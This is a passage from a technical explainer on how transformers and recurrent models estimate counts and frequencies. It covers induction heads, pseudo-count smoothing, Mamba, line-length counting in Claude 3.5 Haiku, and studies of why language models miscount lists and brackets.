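2. A head in the second layer uses the current token as its query and the marks as its keys. Every position whose mark equals the current token gets the same high score, and all others get a score of zero.
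3. The value at each position is its own one-hot token, so the head returns a selective mean of the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current one.

If the current token is $i$, and $n_{ij}$ counts how often token $j$ has followed $i$ so far, the output for $j$ is

$$\frac{n_{ij}}{\sum_{j'} n_{ij'}} .$$

Take the string "abaabba" and predict what comes next. The current token is the a at position 7.

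| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | b | a | a | b | b | a |
| Mark | none | a | b | a | a | b | b |
| Attention weight from position 7 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The head averages b, a and b, which gives (1/3, 2/3). So far b has followed a twice and a has followed a once.

Position 1 needs special treatment because the causal mask lets the first-layer head there attend only to that position, so it would mark the first a as if it had followed another a. The second head would then average four positions and return 1/2 for b. The construction in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving the earliest positions a very low positional score.

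### What training finds first

Edelman and colleagues trained models with two attention layers, no feed-forward layers, and a 16-dimensional residual stream on 100-token sequences from Markov chains with two or three states. The models went through three phases. At first they gave every token the same probability. Then they predicted each token's share of the sequence so far, regardless of the current token, which is the running mean of the one-hot vectors. After a long plateau, the loss dropped sharply and the models switched to predicting how often each token had followed the current one. By then, the attention patterns matched the construction.

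A one-layer model stayed on the plateau even with eight times as much training. In such a model, when the head reads a position, that position contains no information about the previous token, so the head cannot select tokens by what came before them.

Learning the plain mean seems to delay learning the selective mean, which is the better solution. Edelman and colleagues trained some models only on chains whose states are equally common in the long run, so overall token frequencies are useless for prediction. For other models, they added sequences in which the next token does not depend on the current one, so overall frequencies are the best guide. These models took longer to learn the selective mean, although they had seen just as many sequences from the chains. In a simplified model, the first layer gets no gradient until the second layer has begun to favour matching tokens, which may explain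 why the circuit takes time to form even without the added sequences.

Training must also include enough different chains. Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer models on chains with 30 states, varying the number of chains from 1 to 10,000 and the model width from 8 to 512 dimensions. With few chains, wide models memorised the transition probabilities and did badly on new chains. Models with up to 32 dimensions learned neither to memorise nor to estimate. With enough chains and enough dimensions, the models learned to estimate from the context, and the induction pattern appeared in their attention. Training on a single chain also worked if its states were randomly relabelled for every sequence, because memorising the transition probabilities then doesn't help.

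### Why the frequency is not the best prediction

Suppose the current letter has appeared $n$ times before and was followed by the letter a in $n_a$ of those cases. The frequency $n_a/n$ is a poor forecast when $n$ is small. After a single observation it is 0 or 1, and a model that gives probability zero to something that then happens has infinite loss.

The best forecast also depends on which chains are likely in the first place. Let $p$ be the unknown probability that a comes next, and suppose that before any data its density is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\alpha-1}$. With $\alpha = 1$ all values of $p$ are equally likely, and with a small $\alpha$ most chains strongly favour one letter. Multiplying by the probability of the observations gives a density proportional to

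$$p^{\,n_a+\alpha-1}\,(1-p)^{\,n-n_a+\alpha-1} ,$$

and its mean is the prediction with the lowest expected loss:

$$\frac{n_a + \alpha}{n + 2\alpha} .$$

In the formula, $\alpha$ acts as a number of imaginary observations of each letter, called pseudo-counts. This method is called add-constant smoothing, and the case $\alpha = 1$ goes back to Laplace.

| Observations $n$ | Of which a | Frequency | Prediction, $\alpha = 1$ | Prediction, $\alpha = 0.1$ |
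|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.344 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.333 | 0.344 | 0.334 |
| 300 | 100 | 0.333 | 0.334 | 0.333 |

The last three rows have the same frequency but call for different predictions, so a selective mean alone does not contain enough information. Splitting the formula into two parts shows what is missing:

$$\frac{n_a + \alpha}{n + 2\alpha} = \frac{n}{n+2\alpha}\cdot\frac{n_a}{n} \;+\; \frac{2\alpha}{n+2\alpha}\cdot\frac12 .$$

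The best prediction is a weighted average of the frequency and 1/2, and the weights depend on $n$.

The head that Edelman and colleagues constructed returns only the frequency, yet their trained models came close to the optimum. This is partly because they measured predictions at the end of 100 tokens, when each state of a three-state chain has occurred about 33 times and the pseudo-counts matter little. The softmax at the model's output also helps. It takes logarithms of probabilities as input, so the model has to rescale the frequencies before using them. With two letters and a scale of 2, a frequency of 1/2 gives a probability of 0.50, a frequency of 1/3 gives 0.34, and a frequency of 0 gives 0.12. The model therefore never predicts zero, but the correction is the same for 3 observations as for 300.

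### Pseudo-counts from the start token

Since the best prediction is a weighted average, an attention head can compute it exactly if some position supplies the value (1/2, 1/2) with the right weight. D'Angelo and colleagues show that a start token can do this. Let each match have a score of $\beta$, and let the start token have the score $\kappa = \beta + \ln 2\alpha$, so that it counts as $2\alpha$ matches. If $\beta$ is large enough to exclude everything else, the weights are

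$$\text{each match: } \frac{1}{n+2\alpha}, \qquad \text{start token: } \frac{2\alpha}{n+2\alpha} ,$$

and the output for a is $(n_a+\alpha)/(n+2\alpha)$. In the example, with $\alpha = 1$, the three matches get a weight of 1/5 each and the start token gets 2/5. The prediction for a is 1/5 + 2/5 × 1/2 = 0.4, as in the table. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the start token has the value $1/V$ for each of them and counts as $\alpha V$ matches.

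As matches accumulate, the head's average moves from 1/2 towards the frequency at the right rate. Unlike the counting methods above, this method needs no feed-forward layer to recover $n$ from the start token's share.

Weak attention to non-matching tokens can also smooth the prediction. Suppose the attention scores of matches are only 2 higher in the example, and the head again ignores position 1. The non-matching positions 3, 6 and 7 hold a, b and a, and each counts as $e^{-2} = 0.135$ of a match. The probability for b is then 0.63 instead of 0.67, slightly closer to its share of 1/2 among all six positions. The head mixes the frequency after the current token with the frequency in the whole text, and gives more weight to the whole text when matches are rare. Language models before neural networks mixed frequencies in a similar way, usually with fixed proportions.

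The weakness of this method is that non-matching tokens accumulate as the text grows. To keep their total effect equal to one pseudo-count per letter, the lead must be about 3.9 at 100 tokens and 8.5 at 10,000. A copying head needs the same logarithmic growth to avoid dilution. The start token's contribution does not grow with the text.

D'Angelo and colleagues tested both methods on chains with five symbols, where the next token depends on the last two. Their circuit has one first-layer head for each of the two previous tokens, and the second layer scores positions higher when their marks match in both places than when they match in only one. They compared this circuit, with its weights set by hand, to the same simplified architecture after training and to an ordinary two-layer transformer with feed-forward layers and layer normalisation.

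- With independent random probabilities for every pair of tokens and no start token, a hand-set head with extremely sharp attention reproduced plain frequencies and did badly on short sequences. The trained models spread some attention over partial matches and came close to the best possible prediction.
- With a start token, the trained models attended to exact matches and to the start token, and again came close to the optimum.
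- In another kind of chain, pairs that end in the same token have similar successors. Partial matches then carry real information, and the trained models used them even with a start token. They beat add-constant smoothing for every constant tested. So did the hand-set circuit, with only two trainable numbers, and the trained models gave more weight to agreement on the most recent token.

In addition to the matching losses, the attention patterns and learned weight matrices have the predicted structure. However, the design helped with the start-token result. D'Angelo and colleagues fixed the start token's vector at the neutral average, so training only had to find how much attention to give it. A language model would also have to learn a neutral value.

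The pseudo-counts are part of the weights, so they reflect the training data. Lepage and colleagues trained on 30-state chains with $\alpha = 0.1$ and tested on chains with other values of $\alpha$. For a successor not seen in 33 observations, the best prediction is 0.0028 if $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.016 if $\alpha = 1$. Their standard model did very well when the test $\alpha$ was near the training value, but its error grew considerably as the test $\alpha$ rose.

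### How close trained models come to the Bayesian optimum

Add-constant smoothing is the best rule for only one family of sources. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) compares transformers with a Bayesian predictor that knows how the sequences are generated but not the probabilities used to generate the current one. No predictor with the same information has a lower expected loss. The losses below are in bits, so a predictor that gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 has a loss of one bit.

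The simplest source is a biased coin. One two-layer model was trained on coins whose probability of a 1 was either 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with any probability from 0 to 1. For the second kind, the best forecast of the probability that the next toss is a 1 is $(n_1+1)/(n+2)$, where $n_1$ is the number of ones in the $n$ tosses so far. For the first kind, the odds that the coin's probability is 0.8 rather than 0.2 are $4^{\,n_1-n_0}$, where $n_0$ is the number of zeros, so the forecast depends on the difference between the two totals. It is 0.68 after two ones in three tosses and almost exactly 0.8 after twenty in thirty, although the frequency of ones is 2/3 both times. An attention head with a start token can't produce this rule by averaging alone, so a nonlinear step has to follow.

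Feder and Urbanke tested both models on coins with a probability of 0.2 or 0.8. Over 256 predictions, the model with the narrower training had a loss 2.293 bits lower than the other. The difference between the two corresponding Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits.

Harder sources require the model to pool frequencies across contexts. In one, each token stands for a pair of symbols, one with 2 possible values and one with 8, and each symbol follows its own chain. The assignment of pairs to the 16 tokens changes with every sequence, so the model has to discover it. The table gives the extra loss after 1,024 tokens, compared with a predictor that knows the true probabilities.

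| Predictor | Extra loss (bits per token) |
|---|---|
| Two-layer transformers, two runs | 0.143 and 0.134 |
| Bayesian predictor that treats the tokens as 16 unrelated states | 0.124 |
| Eight-layer transformers, two runs | 0.040 and 0.040 |
| Bayesian predictor that knows pairs exist | 0.038 |

The two-layer models do slightly worse than a method that estimates each token's successors separately, while the eight-layer models clearly use the hidden structure. The eight-layer models also had four times as much training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth.

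Another source has 64 tokens whose successors all depend on one shared set of preferences. When a token appears for the first time, an induction head has no earlier occurrence to match, but the rest of the text still helps predict what comes next. In such cases, after 64 tokens in the hardest setting, the loss of a predictor that used only overall token counts was 0.211 bits higher than the Bayesian predictor's. The transformer's was only 0.012 bits higher.

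Feder and Urbanke suggest that attention selects and accumulates the counts and the feed-forward layers learn the map from counts to forecasts. They did not check for this inside the models, and they note that equal losses do not prove that a model computes the Bayesian formula. The start-token circuit shows that attention could do both jobs, at least for add-constant smoothing.

Some models also adjust how much context they condition on to suit the sequence. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, trained transformers on a mixture of Markov chains, in which the next token depends on either the previous token or the previous three. A rule based on three tokens can represent any rule based on one, but it divides the evidence among many more contexts, so each estimate rests on fewer observations. On sequences from the simpler chains, the trained models used the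 frequencies of tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, and on the others they used the frequencies of tokens that had followed the last three.

### When the source changes partway

Pooling the whole text is the best strategy only if the source stays the same. If the source changes, an average over more past cases takes longer to adjust. Suppose b has followed a in 20 of 100 cases, and the true probability then jumps from 0.2 to 0.8. After 100 more cases the frequency is still only about 0.5, and after 900 it is about 0.74.

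Transformers trained only on unchanging sources adapt slowly when the source changes. Feder and Urbanke tested a model trained on tokens that combine two independent chains with eight states each. After token 256, they replaced the transition probabilities of one chain or both. The model's loss jumped and then fell slowly, as it did for a Bayesian predictor that assumes a fixed source. At token 1,024, a quarter of the text still came from the old source. Replacing both chains should add twice as much loss as replacing one, or 0.345 bits, and the measured increase was 0.350 bits. The doubling shows that the model treated the two chains separately, though any method that does so would produce the same result.

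Models can learn to adapt to a change partway through a sequence if their training includes such changes, as Dudley and colleagues found with small forecasting models. The change came somewhere between steps 10 and 20 of each 30-step training sequence, and always at step 12 in the test. For models without advance notice of the change, error rose almost tenfold above its usual level on the first prediction afterward and took several more observations to recover. These models matched an ideal baseline that considers every possible change point, fits a rule to the data since that point, and weights the resulting forecasts by how well each fits the data. Before the change, they were slightly less accurate than a model that was given its timing, probably because they allowed for the possibility that the change had already happened.

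The results were similar for sequences generated by a linear dynamical system, where each state depends on the one before. Dudley and colleagues did not study Markov chains, and the changes came only in the middle of short sequences, so it is unclear how well the skill carries over to long texts with several changes.

### A recurrent network that keeps the counts

Mamba is a recurrent architecture that passes a state from each token to the next instead of attending to earlier ones. Its main update is

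$$H_t = a_t H_{t-1} + \tilde x_t b_t^\top ,$$

where $H_t$ is a matrix, $a_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old state survives, and the last term depends on the most recent tokens. The vectors $\tilde x_t$ and $b_t$ come from a convolution, a short sliding window that combines the current token with the ones just before it.

Mamba can store the totals that an attention head divides away. In Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *From Markov to Laplace*, the construction sets $a_t = 1$ and adds one to a cell of $H$ for every observed transition. After "abaabba" the state holds these counts:

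| | Next a | Next b |
|---|---|---|
| After a | 1 | 2 |
| After b | 2 | 1 |

The row for the current token is (1, 2). Adding one to each count and dividing by the new total gives 0.4 and 0.6, the same prediction that attention gives with a start token. Here the division comes last, so the counts are available until then.

In experiments, a single Mamba layer matched add-constant smoothing closely. A two-layer transformer matched it less closely, and a one-layer transformer failed. Like the transformer's first layer, Mamba's convolution lets each update depend on the previous token. Mamba failed without the convolution, while a stripped-down version with the convolution and no other special parts succeeded. On ordinary text, a convolution also lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 30.68 to 27.55 for a small Mamba model and from 29.28 to 28.67 for a transformer.

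A stored count is also easy to discard. Bondaschi and colleagues trained Mamba on two-letter sequences in which a special token, with a probability of 1% at each step, marked the start of a new chain. The model learned to set $a_t$ to about zero at that token, which clears the counts, and to one everywhere else. A softmax head has no state to clear. To ignore the old chain, it would have to give a low score to every position before the latest switch, so those positions would need to carry information that distinguishes them from later ones.

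Keeping counts takes much more memory when predictions depend on more than one previous token. If the next letter depends on the last $k$ letters of a two-letter alphabet, there are $2^k$ contexts, and a recurrent network must keep counts for all of them because any one could come up next. Bondaschi and colleagues prove that for any recurrent model that approximates the best prediction at every step, the size of the state multiplied by the number of bits per entry must grow in proportion to $2^k$, however many layers the model has. A transformer can instead look back at the text and average only over the places that match its current context. The best known construction needs three layers and a width that grows only linearly with $k$.

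## Counts and averages in large language models

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete account of a count inside a large model. It traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps track of the number of characters on a line. Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed line width, so a model that predicts such text has to predict the line breaks. It has to do this from tokens, which aren't labeled with their length in characters.

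In a text wrapped at 50 characters, the current line "element with atomic number 13, also called" has 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", would bring it to 51 with the space before it, so the correct next token is a newline. "Tin" would bring it to 46 and would fit. Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and Haiku predicted the line breaks with high probability by the third line.

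### Estimating characters from tokens

The number of characters since the last newline is a total, and a softmax head normally returns an average. A toy construction by Gurnee and colleagues gets around this by using the newline as an attention sink. Every token after the newline gets the same small weight $\alpha$, and the newline gets the rest. The newline's value is zero and each other token's value is its length $c_i$ in characters, so after $j$ tokens the head returns

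$$(1-\alpha j)\cdot 0 + \alpha c_1 + \dots + \alpha c_j = \alpha\,(c_1 + \dots + c_j) .$$

The weights still sum to one, but the newline takes the weight left over from the other tokens, so the head divides the total character count by the constant $1/\alpha$ instead of the number of tokens. With $\alpha = 0.05$, tokens of 5, 3 and 8 characters give $0.05 \times (5 + 3 + 8) = 0.8$, and dividing by 0.05 recovers the total of 16.

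The padding must shrink as the line grows. If each token has an exponentiated score of 1, the newline's must be $1/\alpha - j$ after $j$ tokens to keep each token's attention weight at $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, that is 17 after three tokens and 1 after nineteen. The newline's score must therefore depend on how far back it is, and at this $\alpha$ the construction fails on lines of more than 20 tokens.

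Haiku's heads do something rougher. Each of the important heads in the first layer, called layer 0, attends almost only to the last newline for the first $s$ tokens of a line. After that it spreads its attention over the most recent tokens, up to $r$ of them, and the newline's share falls to zero. If $a$ is the newline's share and $\mu$ is the average length of a token, about 4 characters, the head's estimate is roughly

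$$a\,s\mu + (1-a)\,(s+r)\mu + \text{correction} .$$

When the head attends only to the newline, the line is still short, and the newline's value adds weight to a count of about $s\mu$. When the head doesn't attend to the newline at all, the line has at least $s+r$ tokens, and the head writes a count of about $(s+r)\mu$. In between, its output is a weighted average of the two. The token embeddings, which encode token length, correct this estimate by raising it when the tokens are longer than average and lowering it when they are shorter.

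One of these heads attends to the newline for about four tokens and then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. While it attends to the newline, its output favours counts of 5 to 20 characters and suppresses counts of 30 to 80. After that, it favours a count of about 40, which equals eight tokens of five characters each. If the tokens it attends to have fewer than four characters, its output shifts towards 10 to 35, and if they have five or more, it shifts towards counts above 40.

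A single head can't distinguish a line of 15 tokens from one of 25 once the newline's share has reached zero. Haiku's heads therefore differ in $s$ and $r$, so that each covers a different part of the line, and the residual stream adds up their outputs. The summed output of five heads in layer 0 predicts the true character count with an $R^2$ of 0.93. With eleven heads from the first two layers, this rises to 0.97. The heads in layer 1 work the same way but also read the estimate from layer 0 and refine it. Gurnee and colleagues left feed-forward layers out of this analysis because attention heads affect the count about four times as much.

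Haiku's heads estimate the character count afresh at every position, from the number of tokens since the newline and the typical length of a token, whereas a text-wrapping program would keep an exact total by adding the length of each new token. Probes that read the count after layer 1 have a typical error of about 5 characters, or roughly one token. Gurnee and colleagues found ten internal features that each respond to a range of counts, for example 35 to 55 characters. These ranges get wider as the count grows, so the estimate gets coarser along the line.

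### Why the count is a curve

Haiku represents the character count along a winding curve in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues found this curve by averaging the residual stream vectors after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation along it. Haiku therefore does not store the count along a single direction, even though a linear regression on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985.

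Storing counts along a single direction would leave large neighbouring counts very close together after layer normalisation, as with the stored totals described earlier. A curve that bends through several dimensions keeps neighbours apart without making any vector very long. Giving each count its own dimension would also keep them apart, but it would take 150 dimensions.

The other disadvantage appears when the model compares the count with the line width. If the count $i$ and the width $k$ were single numbers, the attention score would be proportional to $ik$, which keeps growing with $i$ instead of peaking near the end of the line. The lookup head of Strobl and colleagues has the same problem and solves it by adding a component, $-j^2$, to the key. Haiku instead places the counts on a curve, where a linear map can rotate the vector for count $i$ to align with the vector for a width slightly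 larger than $i$. The score then peaks when the line is almost full.

Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads, which they call boundary heads, that compare the number of characters in the current line with the line width. In the residual stream, the vectors for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. A boundary head's query and key matrices raise the similarity to nearly 1 for widths slightly larger than the count. The newline token holds the width of its line, so these heads attend to the newline when the current line is nearly full. One boundary head responds similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters, but other heads peak at different distances, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes the two cases. Late in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate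 words that fit from words that don't. On real data this boundary scored 0.91 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect classification scores 1.

### Interventions and the "@@" illusion

The regression result does not show that Haiku uses the count, just as the depth probes did not settle the question for brackets. The usual check, described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), is to remove the direction a probe has found and measure the change in performance.

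Haiku's count passes such a check. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the count subspace from one early layer, the loss rose sharply where the next token was a newline and changed little elsewhere. They also edited the count in the "aluminum" text by subtracting the average vector for 42 characters at the last two tokens and adding the average for some other count. The newline prediction changed accordingly, and editing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough. An equivalent edit to the number of characters remaining also worked.

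Gurnee and colleagues also used this mechanism to fool the model. Some of the counting heads normally attend from one newline to the previous one, but they also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list changes to code, where a count might sensibly start. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" text without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it as well as to the newline. This disrupted the newline prediction, which had a probability of 0.79 in the original text. Of the 180 character pairs they then tried, most lowered the probability only moderately, and the few that lowered it sharply were mostly code symbols or delimiters. Pairs that drew more attention away from the newline also tended to lower the probability more, which links the failure to these heads.

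To know how wide the lines are, Haiku has to combine the lengths of several earlier lines. A running mean would be the obvious method, but Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether Haiku uses the maximum or an exponentially weighted moving average. After lines of 40, 40, 40 and 60 characters, the maximum would be 60 and any average would be lower, but the synthetic texts had the same line width throughout.

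The original line-wrapping study covers a single model. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) ran the line-wrapping test on open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, and found that a model's size alone does not determine how well it places line breaks.

### Readable counts and wrong answers

Models that place line breaks well can still fail when a user asks them to count. Line breaks are common in training data, and each one gives the model feedback on its count, while requests to count items in a list are much rarer. Several studies from 2026 found that a probe can read the correct count from a model's activations even when the model gives a wrong answer. They disagree about why the correct count does not reach the answer. All of them tested open-weight models with at most 72 billion parameters, so the results may not hold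 for the strongest current systems.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five models how often "apple" appears in a list of ten apples. Llama 3.2 1B answered 8 and Llama 3.2 3B answered 14, every time. Linear probes predicted the number of words from Llama 1B's activations with an $R^2$ above 0.99 at every layer after the embedding. Venkatesh attributes the wrong answers to a feed-forward layer about 85% to 93% of the way through the network, which replaces the count with a fixed wrong number. To find this layer, Venkatesh used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to the residual stream after each layer, and noted where the favoured number changed. In Llama 1B, it changed from 12 to 8 at the feed-forward layer in block 14.

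Venkatesh then disabled that layer in Llama 1B by setting its output to zero. In Llama 3B, he replaced the output of the corresponding layer with its average on lists of ten different words.

| True count | Llama 1B, unchanged | Llama 1B, layer's output set to zero | Llama 3B, layer's output replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 13 |
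| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 |

With the layer disabled, Llama 3B's answers are within one of the true count, so something close to the count reaches the output when the layer doesn't disrupt it. Llama 3B also counted correctly when commas or line breaks separated the words. In Llama 1B, disabling the layer only replaced one wrong answer with another, so the layer cannot be the whole explanation there.

The probe results also leave room for doubt. In Venkatesh's prompts, a longer list makes the prompt longer, and running means leave traces of position in the residual stream, as explained above. A probe could therefore have read the prompt's length, which would predict the answer perfectly even if the model had not counted any apples.

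Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, argues that the models miscount because their output layer can't read the count they hold internally. The models read a passage and had to say, for example, how many cats it mentions, with dogs and other animals as distractors. Probes recovered the count with an $R^2$ above 0.99, but the directions they found were almost perpendicular to the output layer's rows for digits (cosine similarity of at most 0.032).

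Garcia's own repairs suggest that this is at most part of the problem. The table shows Qwen3 8B's accuracy before and after the repairs.

| Version of Qwen3 8B | Only digits allowed as the answer | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13.7% | 7.2% |
| Nine digit rows of the output layer retrained | 60.7% | 0.0% |
| Small adjustment to the attention queries and values | 96.0% | 83.1% |

Retraining the digit rows helped only when the model had to choose among digits. Adjusting the attention layers changed how the model moves information between positions, and it also worked in free text. After this adjustment, the direction that held the count in an early layer stayed almost perpendicular to the digit rows (average cosine similarity 0.007, against 0.009 before). Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.016, so one would expect any early feature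 that later layers still have to convert into an answer to be nearly perpendicular to those rows. The results better fit Garcia's other conclusion, that attention fails to bring the count to the position where the model answers.

Two other studies found the same gap between a model's internal count and its answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Llama and Qwen models count characters, the correct count appears in early layers and later layers suppress it. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) reports that in models that count objects in images, the internal vectors can match the correct count more closely than the answers do.

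Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, doubt that counting errors have a single cause. They gave seven models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. Qwen 2.5 32B counted every list of ten common words correctly but only 5% of the lists of eleven, usually answering 12. Gemma 2 27B also tended to turn odd numbers into nearby even ones, while Llama 3.1 70B almost always answered too low when it was wrong. These patterns differ from the steady growth in errors with length that dilution would predict in every model. Dilution would also predict more errors when items take more tokens, but all seven models did better on lists of random strings, which use about four times as many tokens per item as common words. Random strings are also easier to tell apart, so this result does not rule out every problem with the input.

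When the models answered wrongly, probes still recovered the true count in 85% to 96% of cases, against about 7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. But a probe trained on lists of 3 to 10 items predicted roughly 10 for every longer list, so it did not find a direction in the residual stream that keeps tracking the count as lists grow. Ait Hou and colleagues add that a successful probe does not show that the output layer uses the same direction. They also tried to correct the errors by multiplying the output of a late feed-forward layer by −0.5. This corrected 20% to 25% of the errors on odd-length lists in two Qwen models but only 5.5% in Gemma 27B. In Qwen 32B, it also made 182 correct answers wrong while fixing 84 wrong ones.

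### Bracket errors in code models

Code models constantly have to count brackets to close them correctly, and here too they often contain the right answer but don't give it. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters on short lines of Python such as "print(str(str(123", which needs three closing brackets. The models' vocabularies have single tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets, so the model has to choose the token with the right number. Every model was perfect when the answer was one or two. Most did poorly with three or four, and the GPT-2 models never got four right.

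Rai and colleagues applied the logit lens to each attention head and feed-forward neuron separately, to see which token its output favoured. Most reliable components were reliable for only one number of brackets. In CodeLlama 7B, 27 of the 1,024 heads reached 70% accuracy on one of the four tasks, six heads on two, and one head on all four. That head, in layer 30, was almost always right, while the full model averaged 96%. The model's errors therefore come from less reliable components, which together outweigh the good ones. Multiplying the output of the most reliable components by between 1.1 and 2 raised some models' accuracy on the task from 0% to about 100%, without harming their general coding ability.

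The good head attends mainly to the name of the first function whose bracket is still open. A less general head that Rai and colleagues examined spreads its attention across the prompt, with most of it on the start token. The more selective head did better here, whereas the small OpenAI model described earlier closes lists by comparing a running mean with a threshold. Rai and colleagues did not examine how the good head finds the right function name, so earlier layers may still use an average to find it.

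### How step-by-step reasoning helps

Counting errors largely disappear when models write out the items before they answer. When Ait Hou and colleagues asked Qwen 32B, Gemma 27B and OLMo 2 32B to do this, all three reached 97% to 100% accuracy on lists of both even and odd length. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked at why in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*. Their models had to count records scattered through a long passage, either directly or after reasoning in writing. When models answered directly on passages of 1,000 tokens, median accuracy across 12 groups of models was 100% for 3 records, 30% for 10 and 0% for 20. Reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the group.

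When Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B answer directly, a set of heads attends from the answer position to most of the records at once. Switching off these heads in Qwen changed the answer by an average of 54.5% of the true count, compared with 4.0% for random heads in the same layers. For Gemma, the figures were 24.7% and 6.0%.

Heads of this kind compute something like a selective mean over the records, which would normally lose the number of records. But the vector at the end of each record also holds a rough running count, which a probe can predict with an $R^2$ of 0.91 in Qwen and 0.83 in Gemma. If each of $N$ records holds its running count, the mean of those counts is $(N+1)/2$, which would still determine the total. For example, the mean is 3 for five records and 5.5 for ten. It is unknown whether the models use the average this way. The running counts are also noisy, and when Shan and colleagues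 assigned each vector to the count whose average vector was nearest, they were right only 46% of the time in Qwen and 40% in Gemma.

Pushing the activations along the direction found by the probe did not reliably raise or lower the model's count, although the probe was accurate. This test used only ten prompts per model. A straight push may also fail because it moves the activation vector off a curved path. In Haiku, the successful edits replaced one point on the curve with another.

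When the models write out their reasoning as a list, some heads concentrate on the next record in the passage just before the model writes the next item. In one example, about 90% of the attention that a Qwen head gave to records went to the correct one. Switching off such heads made Qwen miss the next record 60 percentage points more often and Gemma 80, compared with 10 and 7 for random heads. The models thus replace one average over $N$ records with $N$ separate copies, and the written list keeps the intermediate results that a recurrent network would carry in its state.

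Shan and colleagues tested for an internal counter by using lists without numbers. They copied the model's activations at one list item back to the item before it. If the model relies on these activations to keep its place, it should skip a record. It skipped one in 24 of 30 trials for Qwen and 21 of 30 for Gemma, compared with 0 and 2 when they copied each item's own activations. But the copied activations also contain the content of the record, so the model could be finding its place by city rather than by number. The final answer depends on the written list. Blanking out the model's activations at the original records did not change accuracy, but blanking out the list cut it from 97% to 1% in Qwen and from 70% to 15% in Gemma.

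This method has a different weakness because each lookup can fail. If 1% of lookups fail, a count of 20 records is right about 82% of the time, and if 5% fail, it is right only about 36% of the time. Long texts make lookups harder. With written reasoning, Gemma 4 E4B counted five records correctly in every passage of 1,000 tokens but in only 43% of passages of 20,000 tokens.

### Running means of other features

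A model might keep running means of general properties of a text, such as its topic, its sentiment or the size of the numbers in it, and counting is a special case of this. There is little direct evidence that large models keep such means. The best comes from the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, where six of the twelve heads spread their attention widely. Of the other six, three attend mostly to the last five tokens, two attend to earlier copies of the current token, and one has no clear role.

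The attention weights of the six broad heads split approximately into a factor $p_i$ that depends on the position and a factor $f(x_i)$ that depends on the token:

$$a_{t,i} = \frac{p_i\, f(x_i)}{\sum_{j \le t} p_j\, f(x_j)} .$$

The position factor decays exponentially over about 50 tokens. The denominator is fairly stable from one text to another, although in principle it could make every token's weight depend on all the others. It is an average over many tokens, so it varies less than its terms do, like the running means above. With attention spread evenly over 50 independent tokens, the denominator's standard deviation is about a seventh of $f$'s.

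If the denominator is treated as fixed, the combined output of the six heads is a recency-weighted mean of vectors, each determined only by the identity of its token. If the weight falls by a factor of $e$ every 50 tokens, a token 200 positions back counts for about 2% as much as the current one. The marker that opens every GPT-2 text takes a large share of the attention at first, which weakens these heads for roughly the first 50 tokens, while there is little text to average over. The start token's pseudo-counts dampen the average in a similar way in the Markov chain models.

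Such a mean ignores word order but is useful for identifying the kind of text. Some neurons in the first feed-forward layer respond to it. One distinguishes British from American text, another responds to religious text, and others seem to detect Spanish or emotional language. A simplified formula built from the model's weights roughly predicts when these neurons activate, and mostly places texts on the same side of the threshold as the model does. Its predictions for individual tokens are less accurate, with errors of about 0.5. Because the attention pattern depends somewhat on the current token, the formula also assumes that this token is always "the".

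This analysis gives better evidence than a probe would, because it follows the mean from the heads that write it to neurons that read it. It does not show that the rest of the model uses what those neurons detect. Testing that would require changing the stored mean and checking whether the predicted next words change too, as Gurnee and colleagues did for the character count. The analysis also covers only one layer of a small model from 2019.

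Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) use a different kind of average in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. They replaced the attention of every head in three Pythia models with the average attention that each type of token gives to each other type across a large collection of texts. Early in training, this left the loss unchanged, but the two versions began to diverge around the time that induction heads form. Because this average runs over many texts rather than the prefix of one, the result doesn't show whether a model keeps a running mean.

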